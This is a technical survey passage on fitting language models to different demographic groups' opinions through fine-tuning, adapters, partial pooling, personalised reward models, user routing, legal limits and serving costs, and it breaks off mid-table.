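DPO was roughly three times as far from the real distribution as supervised fine-tuning, and GDPO was the closest in every country. GDPO also came closest in a test with real film reviews, where the model had to give ratings in the same proportions as Amazon customers did.

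A model can state the right opinion and then write a reply that doesn't fit it. GPT-4o judged that the GDPO model's replies expressed the opinion it had just stated only 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 44% to 47% for supervised fine-tuning. The models were small and old even in 2024, and a current one would probably match its replies to its stated opinions much better. GDPO also requires data on the opinion behind each preference. Surveys include this, but most preference datasets don't, so a developer would have to infer it from the text.

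Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can recover much of the variety in a group's answers if the data include enough individual people's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on answers to three large surveys, naming the respondent's demographic group in the prompt. They measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same question agree, and divided the model's figure by the human one. In a group split 60/40, two members agree 52% of the time, so a model that always gives the majority answer has a ratio of 100 to 52, or 1.9. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

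With fewer examples, training sometimes made a model's answers less varied. One model that started with roughly the right variety reached a ratio of 2.2 before it recovered. A small group with a few hundred answers could therefore end up with a narrower model than it started with. The right amount of variety also doesn't guarantee the right opinions, since a model that reverses a 60/40 split has the same ratio as one that reproduces it.

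In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the full spread of the American public's answers to Pew questions. If P(a) is the share of people who gave answer a and Q(a) is the model's probability for it, the loss is −Σ P(a) log Q(a), which is smallest when Q equals P. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance from the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.13. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence by one fixed amount reduced it to 0.17, so about half of the improvement was possible without teaching the model anything about what people think. When Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its ability to write creatively, so training on the whole spread can have side effects too.

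The shares are also only estimates, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, so a model trained to reproduce them copies their sampling error too.

### Whether a set of group models fits together

A city with one adapter per group might want the models to preserve the relationships between groups as well as each group's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tests this with OpinionGPT, a set of adapters each trained on Reddit posts by one group. The researchers put 193 World Values Survey questions to the adapters for ten groups and to the same kind of base model with persona prompts.

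The adapters came closer to the real answers than the prompts did for eight of the ten groups. As in earlier studies, the prompts produced too little disagreement within each group, while the adapters often produced too much.

Neither method reproduced how opinions vary together across groups. In the survey, for example, groups that place more importance on family may also place more on respect for authority. The researchers calculated such links across the ten groups for every pair of questions and compared the real pattern with the simulated ones. Two random halves of the real respondents gave almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.999. The correlation between simulated and real patterns was 0.158 for the prompts and only 0.090 for the adapters. The adapters may have done poorly because each is trained separately, so nothing keeps one group's answers in proportion to another's.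 This matters little to an organisation with one model, but a city could not rely on a set of these models to show where its residents agree and disagree.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, trained the adapters together instead. Their system, PARADE, has one adapter for each attribute value, such as "female" or "aged 30 to 49", and one that everybody shares. The shared adapter learns only the format of a survey, from questions paired with random answers. To answer for a particular kind of person, the system adds the shared adapter to the ones that fit that person:

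W(g) = W + ΔW(shared) + Σ w_d ΔW(d, v)

Here W is a frozen weight matrix of the base model, ΔW(d, v) is the adapter for value v of attribute d, and w_d is a learned weight for that attribute. Each respondent's answers train all the adapters that match that respondent together. Covering the 108 combinations of politics, gender, education, income and marital status described earlier takes 13 attribute adapters and one shared adapter instead of 108 adapters. The model can also produce answers for combinations that never appeared in training.

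With Llama-3.1-8B on the World Values Survey, PARADE predicted 48.4% of individuals' answers correctly, compared with 48.1% for a single adapter trained on everyone's answers and 37.4% for a persona prompt. PARADE matched the spread of answers in the real groups more closely, with a distance of 0.172, compared with 0.288 for the single adapter and 0.266 for the prompt. Knowing the groups thus hardly improved predictions of individuals but considerably improved the match to groups, as expected when membership explains only a little of what people think. Adding adapters relies on the same assumption as adding up a separate effect for each attribute, although training the adapters together weakens that assumption.

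### Fine-tuning on the worst-matched groups

A developer with a limited budget might train only for the groups that a model matches worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* with 63 personas, each combining a country (China, Slovakia or the United States), a sex, an age band and a level of education. They asked the models how important God is in the persona's life, from 1 to 10, and compared 100 answers per persona with real people's answers in the World Values Survey. About half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, while 39% of the Americans answered 10.

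Researchers fine-tuned two models with adapters, each on the five personas it matched worst. These personas were all American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and Chinese for Qwen3-4B, even though a Chinese company built it. The training data were the personas' most common answers to about 200 questions on subjects other than religion, so any improvement on the question about God had to carry over from other topics. Bielik's adapter took 14 minutes to train on one graphics processor.

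Training reduced Bielik's distance from all five target groups, by 16.8% on average. Its distance from the Chinese personas rose by 50.2% on average, with increases for 20 of the 23. The five worst-matched personas were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards, and the largest distance for any persona rose from 0.365 to 0.439. The average distance across all personas outside the target groups did not change significantly, because the distance fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak personas.

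For Qwen, the same procedure made the match worse for four of its five target personas, and the average across all five was 13.9% worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model may have been too small, or its earlier training too strong, but they could not separate these explanations.

The results don't show that either adapter learned much about the people it was meant for. Among the Americans Bielik's adapter had not targeted, six personas improved and six got worse. The Slovaks improved even though the training data included none of their answers. Qwen's adapter learned from mostly secular Chinese respondents, yet it moved the model further from Chinese answers and closer to American ones. Both patterns would appear if the adapters had simply pushed answers up the scale for nearly everyone. With only one test question, such a push looks like cultural learning whenever the target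 group's answers happen to be higher on the scale than the model's.

Giving Bielik's adapter only to the people it was trained for would avoid its harm to the Chinese personas. The same restriction would not have helped with Qwen's adapter, which performed worse for its own target groups than the untrained model did.

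## Borrowing data from other groups when a group is small

For most small groups, training on both the group's own few judgements and the more plentiful judgements of other people produces a more accurate model than training on either alone. But other people's judgements partly reflect different preferences, so adding them can make the model less accurate for a group whose views are unlike everyone else's. Such a group often has the strongest reason to have its own model.

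### How much weight to give a group's own data

Suppose the disability organisation wants to know the share p of its members who prefer response A. If it asks n randomly chosen members, the average squared error is p(1 − p)/n, or about 0.25/n when opinion is fairly evenly split. It could instead use the share among everyone in the city, which has almost no sampling error when thousands of people answer. But if that share differs from the members' share by 10 percentage points, the estimate is off by 0.10 however many people answer, a squared error of 0.01.

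The two errors are equal when n is 25, so the organisation's own data are better when it has more than 25 members. If the difference is only 5 points, the squared error of everyone's data falls to 0.0025, and the organisation needs more than 100 members before its own data are better. If the difference is 2 points, it needs more than 625.

The organisation can also take a weighted average:

estimate = w × (own share) + (1 − w) × (everyone's share)

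If d is the typical difference between a group and everyone, the expected squared error is

w² × 0.25/n + (1 − w)² × d²

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best weight:

w = d² / (d² + 0.25/n)

Statisticians call this partial pooling. With d = 0.10 and n = 40, the weight on the group's own data is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.00625), or about 0.62. If 30% of the 40 members prefer A, compared with 50% of people overall, the estimate for the group is 38%. The table shows the typical error in percentage points when d = 0.10.

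| Members asked | Weight on own data | Own data only | Everyone's data only | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

Borrowing helps most when the two sources are about equally good. With 400 members, it makes almost no difference.

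A developer has to estimate d from the groups' results. Suppose a city asks 40 people in each of many groups, and the variance of the groups' results is 0.01625. Sampling error accounts for 0.00625 of that, which leaves 0.01 for real differences, so d is the square root of that, 0.10. This estimate is unreliable with only a handful of groups. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives the same warning about this calculation in randomised experiments.

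### From a single share to a reward model

A reward model has to score responses that nobody in the group has judged, so a single number isn't enough. The group may agree with other groups about what makes an answer clear but disagree with them about cars. Giving other groups' data the same weight throughout the model would then borrow too little on clarity and too much on cars.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) found that groups in the Pew surveys it used gave very similar answers to many questions, and suggested that a single reward model would have been appropriate for those questions.

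One solution is to keep a shared score and add a correction for each group, as Petrova and colleagues did in HUMAINE. They divided the sum of each person's three corrections by √3 because the sum of three independent, equally variable corrections has √3 times the standard deviation of one.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applied the partial pooling formula to ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. One reward model scored every response, and a separate straight line for each person converted the score into a predicted rating from 0 to 100. The line's slope showed how strongly the person's ratings followed the score, and its offset showed how generous their ratings were. Raj fitted each line to that person's ratings, then moved it towards the average line, moving it further when the person's own line was less certain.

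The typical error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. The single line was more accurate than partial pooling when a person had given about three ratings, but partial pooling was more accurate once they had given five. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line.

Most of the gain came from learning how generously each person rated responses. That doesn't help a model choose between two responses, because raising both predicted ratings by the same amount doesn't change their order. The model picked the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs with or without partial pooling. To learn that a group prefers different responses, a reward model has to change how it scores responses relative to each other.

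### Group Preference Optimization

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a separate module to predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. The method, GPO for short, learns from many groups how one set of opinions tends to go with another. It works in five steps:

1. **Represent each answer.** The base language model reads a survey question together with one answer option and turns them into a list of numbers. GPO pairs this list with the share of a group that chose the option.
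2. **Hide some of a group's answers.** The training program picks a group and randomly divides its data in two. The module sees the shares for one part, between 10 and 100 data points, and has to predict the shares for the other.
3. **Correct the module.** Training adjusts the module, a small transformer with six layers, to make the hidden shares more probable. The base model's weights stay fixed.
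4. **Repeat with other groups.** The module has to predict different answers for different groups, so it learns to use the visible answers as clues.
5. **Add a new group.** The developer gives the module a few of the new group's answers, and it predicts the rest without further training.

The order of the visible answers shouldn't matter, so the module doesn't receive their positions. Each prediction depends only on the visible answers, not on the module's other predictions.

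Zhao, Dang and Grover tested GPO on 22 American demographic groups, using 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and on 14 countries, using 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained the module on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. For each new group, they gave the module 15 examples when using Alpaca-7B as the base model and 20 when using Llama2-13B-chat. Both base models are now outdated.

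GPO's opinion match was higher than the next-best method's, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. For the American groups, the next-best method also learned from many groups, but by fine-tuning the language model itself. In the country tests, that method took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO.

The comparison also included two methods that used only the new group's examples. Fine-tuning the language model separately for each group beat prompting, but training a separate reward model for each group did worse than fine-tuning. Zhao, Dang and Grover suggest that the reward models overfitted, learning accidental features of the few examples they had.

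Each of the fifteen examples summarises the answers of everyone in the group who took the survey, so GPO reduces the number of questions a group has to answer but not the number of members who have to answer them. With only 30 members, the margin of error is still 18 points.

The test conditions also favoured borrowing. All 22 American groups came from the same surveys, and some overlapped, so a Protestant woman from the South belongs to three groups. The groups answered the same questions, so the module could learn from its training groups how Americans generally answered a question before predicting a new group's answer. This may explain part of the module's advantage over separate fine-tuning.

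GPO predicts scores for answers but doesn't write the answers. A developer could use it as a reward model to pick the best of several replies or to train a language model, but Zhao, Dang and Grover tested it only on multiple-choice surveys.

*PluralLLM* (2025) adapts GPO for groups that don't want to hand over their data. The groups build a common module, but each trains it on its own computers, so the organisation could learn from other groups without giving them its members' judgements.

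### Borrowing through a group's name

Giving GPO a description of the group lowered its opinion match with the American groups from 0.946 to 0.926 when it was trained on 80% of those groups. Zhao, Dang and Grover suggest that a small module has too little world knowledge to use the description.

A full language model can make better use of a group's name once it has trained on enough groups. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained one model on 3,229 Pew questions, naming one of 22 American groups in each prompt. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the named group's distribution of answers, and the team tested the model on questions from surveys left out of training.

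Training Llama-2-7B closed an average of 47% of the gap between a persona prompt's score and the best achievable score, which allows for sampling error in the survey. For groups that had not appeared in training, the average was 43%. For one of those groups, people aged 65 and over, the distance between the model's answers and the real ones fell from 0.195 to 0.115; the best achievable distance was 0.013.

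Some of this gain probably came from better predictions of how Americans in general answer surveys. To check whether the model also distinguished between groups, Suh and colleagues compared its answers for six levels of education, only two of which had appeared in training. As in the real data, predictions for one level fitted nearby levels better than distant ones. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

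More data continued to help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement.

### Reward models with shared parts

Several newer reward models learn a set of features from everyone and a few weights for each person. A group can take the place of a person in the same formula:

r_g(x, y) = w₁ φ₁(x, y) + w₂ φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, and each φ is a shared feature. One feature might measure how detailed a response is and another how strongly it favours access by car, although learned features rarely have such clear meanings. The weights show how much group g likes or dislikes each feature. With eight shared features, each group has only eight weights to learn, compared with 4,096 for a separate linear reward model built on 4,096 numbers from a language model.

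*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to adapters. Everyone shares the first of an adapter's two matrices, and each person has their own version of the second. For a square weight matrix, this halves the number of weights to learn from each person's data alone.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested shared features on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length. With ten examples from a new person, the paper's model predicted about 70% of that person's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than guessing.

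They also tried existing reward models as stand-ins for groups, since each reflects the pooled judgements of many real people. They trained on all but one of them and used 50 examples to adapt to the one left out. Shared features matched or beat a single reward model in most cases, but they tested only on responses where at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a reward model's error on new people can exceed its error in training. For a fixed number of ratings, this limit is lowest when each rating comes from a different person, which confirms that more ratings from the same people can't replace more people. If everybody has the same preferences, a model that ignores who gave each rating will generally need fewer examples than one that takes this into account.

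Evidence from real people is weaker. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that shared features predicted 71% of new PRISM participants' choices, compared with 61% for a single reward model. The new participants had supplied an average of fewer than four examples each.

That result is unreliable because of a formatting error in LoRe's published code. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the code stored each rejected response as a list, so the reward model's input had brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses but not chosen ones. When they corrected the error, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. Bose and colleagues confirmed to them that the error had affected the published figures.

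Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. A penalty on large deviations pulls each person's weights towards the shared part, much as partial pooling does for a single proportion. They tested it on 200 people from Community Alignment, half of whom had supplied at least 225 preference pairs.

The shared part predicted choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the original reward model. Adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing the penalty or keeping only the people with the most data made no difference. For 60 new people, adapting to five of their preference pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared part alone, but results varied by about that much between runs.

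The method did find differences that the researchers had planted in simulated people. When those people had strongly conflicting tastes, a person's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's weights did. Differences between real people may be too weak to find this way, or the language model's internal numbers may not capture them. The study fitted weights to individuals, so it does not show whether pooling a whole group's data would reveal a useful deviation. On current evidence, learning from many people improves the shared reward, but adding personal weights has no proven benefit for real people.

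### When borrowing makes a group worse off

Partial pooling assumes that a group differs from the average about as much as groups typically do. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) notes that the standard version treats all the true values as draws from a single bell curve, and that this assumption often fails in practice.

In the streets example, 20% of the minority prefer more closures, compared with 76% of everyone. If the city's other groups typically differ from the average by 10 points, the city uses d = 0.10. With 40 members of the minority, the estimate will average 0.62 × 20% + 0.38 × 76%, or about 42%. With 15 members, the weight on their own answers falls to 0.375 and the estimate averages 55%. The city's model would then recommend closures to a group that mostly opposes them, although the 15 members' answers alone would very probably have shown that opposition.

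With 40 members and d = 0.10, borrowing increases the expected error for any group more than about 16 points from the average. If the differences between groups follow a bell curve, roughly one group in ten is that far away. Borrowing still lowers the average error across all groups, so a developer who checks only the average will miss the harm. Raj's method improved predictions for 72% of participants and worsened them for 28%. Raj recommends checking the results for minorities, because estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average, and these people may come disproportionately from underrepresented populations.

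Shared features can fail even when a group has plenty of data. If no training group cared whether a street has places to sit, the model may have no feature for seating, and no weighting of its existing features can make up for that. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a similar problem in recommender systems, where a compressed model of everyone's tastes can suppress content that a small, unusual group likes.

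Restrictions on the weights can also exclude a group. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so with one shared feature the model has to treat everyone as liking the same thing. In Eldagla and colleagues' test with simulated people who had opposing tastes, LoRe with one feature was right 51% of the time, compared with 89% for their own method, which allows negative weights.

A developer can try to protect unusual groups during training. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train a common set of starting weights that can be adapted to each person with a few examples. Ordinary training would produce starting weights that suit the majority, so their method gives more influence to people whose choices the adapted model predicts badly. They report better results than earlier methods, including for the people who are hardest to predict. The method helps these people only if they appear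 in the training data.

Borrowing from similar groups is safer than borrowing from everyone. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared survey answers between countries. Among the six countries whose opinions the model DeepSeek-R1 matched worst, Jordan, Libya and Egypt had similar opinions, while Bangladesh, China and Myanmar matched other countries poorly. A developer with little data from Libya could borrow mainly from Egypt and Jordan, but a model for Myanmar would need more answers from people in Myanmar.

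## Serving many groups from one system

One graphics processor can serve a base model with hundreds of adapters, so hardware seldom stops a developer from giving each group its own model. The harder problems are deciding when a user's group should affect the answer and finding out which group the user belongs to.

Suppose a resident asks the city's assistant, "Should the city expand car-free streets?" The system first has to determine whether the answer should depend on the resident's group. If it should, the system has to identify the group before a router can pick the weights used to generate the reply.

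### Whether the answer should depend on the group

Many answers should be the same whoever asks. A wheelchair user and a cyclist who ask how many streets the city closed last year should get the same number. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) call an answer counterfactually invariant if its substance and tone stay the same when the prompt changes only in a detail that is irrelevant to the request.

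The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (black or white) or gender (female or male). An AI model then labelled each pair under a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: both versions should get the same answer | 1,737 | 67% | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent: a correct answer needs the detail | 379 | 15% | Notable female or male filmmakers |
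| Agnostic: either approach is acceptable | 466 | 18% | Advice before a blind date |

Even among the health questions, 77% of pairs were invariant. Under the policy, a pair is dependent if, for example, the detail changes a medical risk or which people the answer should name. Differences in what the two groups would like to hear don't count, although they are the basis of group alignment. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on debatable judgements about when demographics should matter.

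The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A recommendation about car-free streets has to put someone's priorities first, and there is no correct answer for a group's model to distort, but the model could distort the facts behind the recommendation. A sensible rule is to give every group the same facts and to vary the recommendation only on questions where surveys show that the groups' majorities want different things.

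Ordinary training doesn't follow such a rule. Demir and colleagues had a reward model score identical responses under both versions of a prompt. It scored the version with a white person higher in 69% of comparisons and the version with a man higher in 74%. It also scored a response somewhat higher under the prompt it was written for, which teaches a policy to tailor its answers. When the team trained a small model against these scores, its answers became more helpful, but the differences between demographic versions grew.

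The most successful remedy compares the two sets of responses under one prompt. The training program swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the responses written for a man, scores them alongside the responses written for a woman, and penalises any gap between the two average scores. This slowed the growth of the differences but did not stop it, so a city should check its shared base model for unwanted differences before it adds any adapters.

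Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (*ConsistencyAI*, 2025) looked for such differences in 25 commercial and open models, most of them now outdated. They asked each model for facts on 15 topics, 100 times per topic, with a different persona in the prompt each time. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 being identical. The average score was 0.86, and scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok-4.

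A model's answers also vary when the same person repeats a question. As a control, the team asked each model one question about genetically modified food 100 times with a single persona. For 20 of the 25 models, answers varied more across personas than within the control. When the team compared only the organisations and other names in the answers, this held for only 14 models, which suggests that emphasis changed more than the facts. The control is limited because it used only one persona and one topic.

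Some of the differences followed age and sex. When asked whether the border between the United States and Mexico is secure, Qwen3-Max opened some answers with enforcement and others with geography. The personas who got enforcement averaged 39 years old and were 51% female, while those who got geography averaged 21 and were 64% female. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its youngest personas simpler answers, with comparisons such as showing a library card. Banyas and colleagues think that adapting to children may be desirable, but that framing a political subject differently for men and women could deepen divisions. Qwen3-Max varied its framing without being asked to, and a user who sees only one of the answers can't notice the difference.

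### Finding out which group a user belongs to

The simplest method is to ask users for their group. A city could let residents choose a group, or none, in their settings. Some people will pick a group they don't belong to, but this usually harms nobody, and they may prefer that group's answers.

An account can also determine which model a person gets. Everyone who logs in through the disability organisation gets its model and knows why. Residents would not know why if the city looked up their disability permits and switched models without telling them. Accounts can also select the wrong model when people share them, or when a carer who can walk asks on behalf of someone who can't.

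The third option is to infer the group from what the user writes, as some consumer services already do for age. Many requests contain little evidence of the user's group, as did the Reddit posts in Zhao, Xiao and colleagues' study. A long conversation history provides more, but inferences from interests or style are most likely to be wrong about people who are unusual for their group.

The router has to be more accurate when the group is smaller. In the streets example, 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority prefer answer A, which recommends closures. The table compares giving everyone A with giving each group its own answer. The last column assumes the router misplaces the same share of each group.

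| Minority's share of users | Satisfied if everyone gets A | Satisfied with perfect routing | Error rate at which routing stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 43% |
| 20% | 76% | 88% | 16% |
| 10% | 83% | 89% | 8% |
| 5% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 4% |

If the minority makes up 20% of users and the router's error rate is 10%, nearly a third of the people who get the minority's answer belong to the majority. A router that estimates probabilities can avoid most of the damage by giving the minority's answer only to users who are more than 57% likely to belong to the minority. But minority members whom the router can't identify are no better off than before.

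Some people belong to groups whose models give conflicting recommendations, like the 25-year-old wheelchair user described earlier. Ranking the groups in a fixed order would let the developer decide which part of a person's identity counts. The system could instead add several adapters together, as Cao and colleagues' PARADE does, or show both recommendations and label each with the group whose views it reflects. Showing both gives the user more to read but lets them choose.

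Users should also be able to switch groups or leave. Separate adapters make this easy, because the system can send the next request to another adapter or to the base model alone. If a user switches or leaves mid-conversation, the system should also reprocess the earlier messages, because its stored calculations for them come from the old adapter. Leaving as a labeller is harder, because a member's judgements can be deleted from the data but still influence the adapter until the developer retrains it.

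### Legal limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the information that a router needs. An organisation may not process data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health (including disability), sexual orientation or certain other characteristics unless an exception applies. For a chat assistant, the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. Age, gender, income and education are not covered by this ban, but they are still personal data, so an organisation needs a legal basis to process them.

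A router that infers religion from a user's messages probably needs the same consent as one that collects it directly, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. Users must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Consent must also be freely given, which is harder for a city to ensure because residents may not feel free to refuse a public authority. The EU's AI Act separately bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer traits including race, religion or political opinions.

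Unequal treatment is a separate problem. EU directives forbid discrimination by ethnic origin or sex in the supply of goods and services, though they allow some differences by sex that serve a legitimate aim. The EU's rules on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation mainly cover employment, but many member states go further. A less complete answer about housing benefits could count as worse treatment, but it is unclear whether a different recommendation about streets would.

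In the United States, the rules vary by state and sector. Many state privacy laws require consent or an opt-out for sensitive data. Federal discrimination law is strictest on jobs, housing and credit, and the credit rules cover age and marital status as well as race and sex. A developer should therefore switch group adapters off for questions about loans, rent and hiring. California's own discrimination law, the Unruh Act, applies to businesses of every kind.

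An American city must also follow the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts examine government distinctions by race most strictly, distinctions by sex somewhat less strictly, and distinctions by age or disability much more leniently. So a city could defend a model for people with limited mobility far more easily than one for an ethnic group. A 2025 executive order requires the AI models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Banyas and colleagues take this to mean that factual answers should not vary with the user. A model trained to sound like one party's voters would be hard to reconcile with the order.

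### One base model and many adapters

Once the system knows the group, the router can select its adapter. Storing N adapters and one base model takes

total storage = S(base) + N × S(adapter)

as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) sets out. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Scute*, put a rank-64 adapter at 0.34 GB. Thirteen groups therefore need about 20 GB with adapters and 208 GB with full models. For the 108 combinations of five attributes described earlier, the figures are 53 GB and 1,728 GB.

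Adapters also let different groups share most of the computation. A layer with weights W and a group's correction BA turns its input x into

Wx + BAx

The first term uses the same weights for everyone, so the processor can calculate it for a batch of requests at once. It then adds the second, much smaller term for each request, using that user's adapter.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) found in *S-LoRA* that adding adapters slowed serving only slightly. On one processor, a seven-billion-parameter model handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The system keeps most adapters in the computer's main memory and fetches only those that the current batch needs. When the researchers merged each adapter into its own copy of the model, they got 2.04 requests per second with five copies, and 100 copies did not fit in memory.

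Some adapters are even smaller because they store only a few vectors per layer for each group. Walker and Baraniuk served between 64 and 1,024 of these on one processor, at 1.5 to at least 2.5 times the request rate of equivalent LoRA adapters. Nobody has shown that these adapters can represent a group's opinions as well as larger ones do.

Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) describe a company with more than a thousand adapters in use in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*. These serve products rather than demographic groups, but a city would face similar problems. They estimate that each adapter for a 200 GB model takes up 2 GB, so 500 would take up a terabyte. On one of the company's base models, the five most popular adapters received over 70% of requests, so a developer could merge each of those into its own copy of the base model and let the rest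 share a copy.

Adapters of different sizes interfere with one another when they share a processor. When a rank-8 adapter shared a processor with a rank-128 one, the slowest 5% of requests to the rank-8 adapter waited at least 84% longer for the first word than when it ran alone. If a city gives large groups bigger adapters because they have more data, people in small groups may get slower answers. Using one adapter size for every group avoids this slowdown.

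Adapters add computation to every word the model writes. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the adapter partway through an answer and lets the base model finish. This let the system handle up to three times as many requests and lowered accuracy by an average of 2.9% relative to keeping the adapter, but the tests covered only ordinary tasks. A group's model might open with the group's recommendation and then drift back to the base model's view, so a developer should test for this before using the method.

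### A router that learns which adapters to use

A developer doesn't have to assign one adapter to each group. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, train eight adapters together with a router that chooses two of them for each piece of text, based on both the request and the user's demographic profile. The system, CuMA, works in four steps:

1. A separate language model turns a description such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand" into a list of numbers, e.
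2. At each layer, the router joins e to the main model's current representation of the text, h, and calculates a score for each adapter: s = W_r [h, e], where W_r holds the router's learned weights.
3. The router keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights that sum to one: g_i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over the two chosen adapters). Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
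4. The layer adds the two weighted corrections to its usual output: h′ = W₀h + Σ g_i B_i A_i h.

Training adjusts the router and the adapters together, with no adapter labeled as belonging to a group. An extra penalty stops the router from sending everything to the same few adapters.

Sun and colleagues argue that a model without this separation suffers "mean collapse". Suppose two groups' values lie in separate clusters with centres μ₁ and μ₂, and the groups make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the data. If a single bell curve has to fit both clusters, the best centre for it is

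μ = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

If the groups are equal in size and centred on 2 and 8 on an opinion scale, each with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted curve centres on 5. Opinions near 5 are about 2% as common as opinions near 2 or 8, so the model ends up with a position that hardly anyone holds.

The proof assumes that the model can produce only one peak, but a language model gives each possible answer its own probability, so it can put half on 2 and half on 8. It can also use a profile in the prompt to answer differently for different people, and CuMA's own prompts include the profile. The argument describes what might go wrong when conflicting examples update the same weights, but it doesn't prove that a single model must collapse.

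The experiments somewhat support the router. On WorldValuesBench, which asks a model to predict people's answers to the World Values Survey from their profiles, CuMA with Llama-3.1-8B was right 50.46% of the time. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight of a single model, reached 45.25%. The distribution of CuMA's answers was also closer to that of the real answers, with a distance of 0.187 compared with 0.221 for full fine-tuning.

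With another base model, Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning scored 45.54% and CuMA scored 50.64%. Without demographics in the router, CuMA scored 47.08%, so the demographic input accounts for about 3.6 of the 5.1 points gained over full fine-tuning.

The single-adapter baseline looks weak. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 34.3%, below the 37.1% for a persona prompt that required no training. Cao and colleagues' single adapter scored 48.1% on the same survey with a Llama model of the same size. The two tests used different samples, but a gap of nearly 14 points suggests that training the baseline better could have narrowed CuMA's lead over it.

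Sun and colleagues also report that CuMA's written replies beat the base model's in 78% of comparisons on the Community Alignment data. GPT-4o both supplied the training rewards and judged the comparisons, so the result partly shows that the model learned to write replies that GPT-4o rates highly. Five researchers who checked 100 samples mostly agreed with GPT-4o's judgments, but they relied on published cultural profiles, and no members of the groups took part.

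The router shared adapters more on questions where groups should agree. The adapters it chose for different groups overlapped by 76.4% on the same mathematics problem and by 18.2% on the same question about values. Two random choices of two adapters from eight would overlap by 18% to 25%, depending on how overlap is calculated, so the 18.2% figure alone is not evidence that the router learned meaningful differences between cultures. The 76.4% figure shows that the router still changed some adapters depending on the group, even for the same mathematics problem.

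CuMA is slower than a single adapter. On Qwen3-8B, even with small adapters, the first word took 124.5 milliseconds to appear instead of 45.5, and the model wrote about a fifth fewer words per second. A user would barely notice either difference. A missing or wrong profile is a more serious problem, which Sun and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

### Folding specialists into one model

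*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models only during training. It first trains a reward model on everyone's preference pairs. For each minority group, it then trains a copy of that model further on the group's own pairs to produce a specialist. Finally, it distills the specialists into a single student model, using all the pairs. For each pair, the student learns from the person's actual choice and also learns to match the preference probability given by the specialist for that person's group.

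The table gives the percentage of preference pairs that each reward model predicted correctly on two datasets, PersonalLLM and DSP.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM: minority | PersonalLLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
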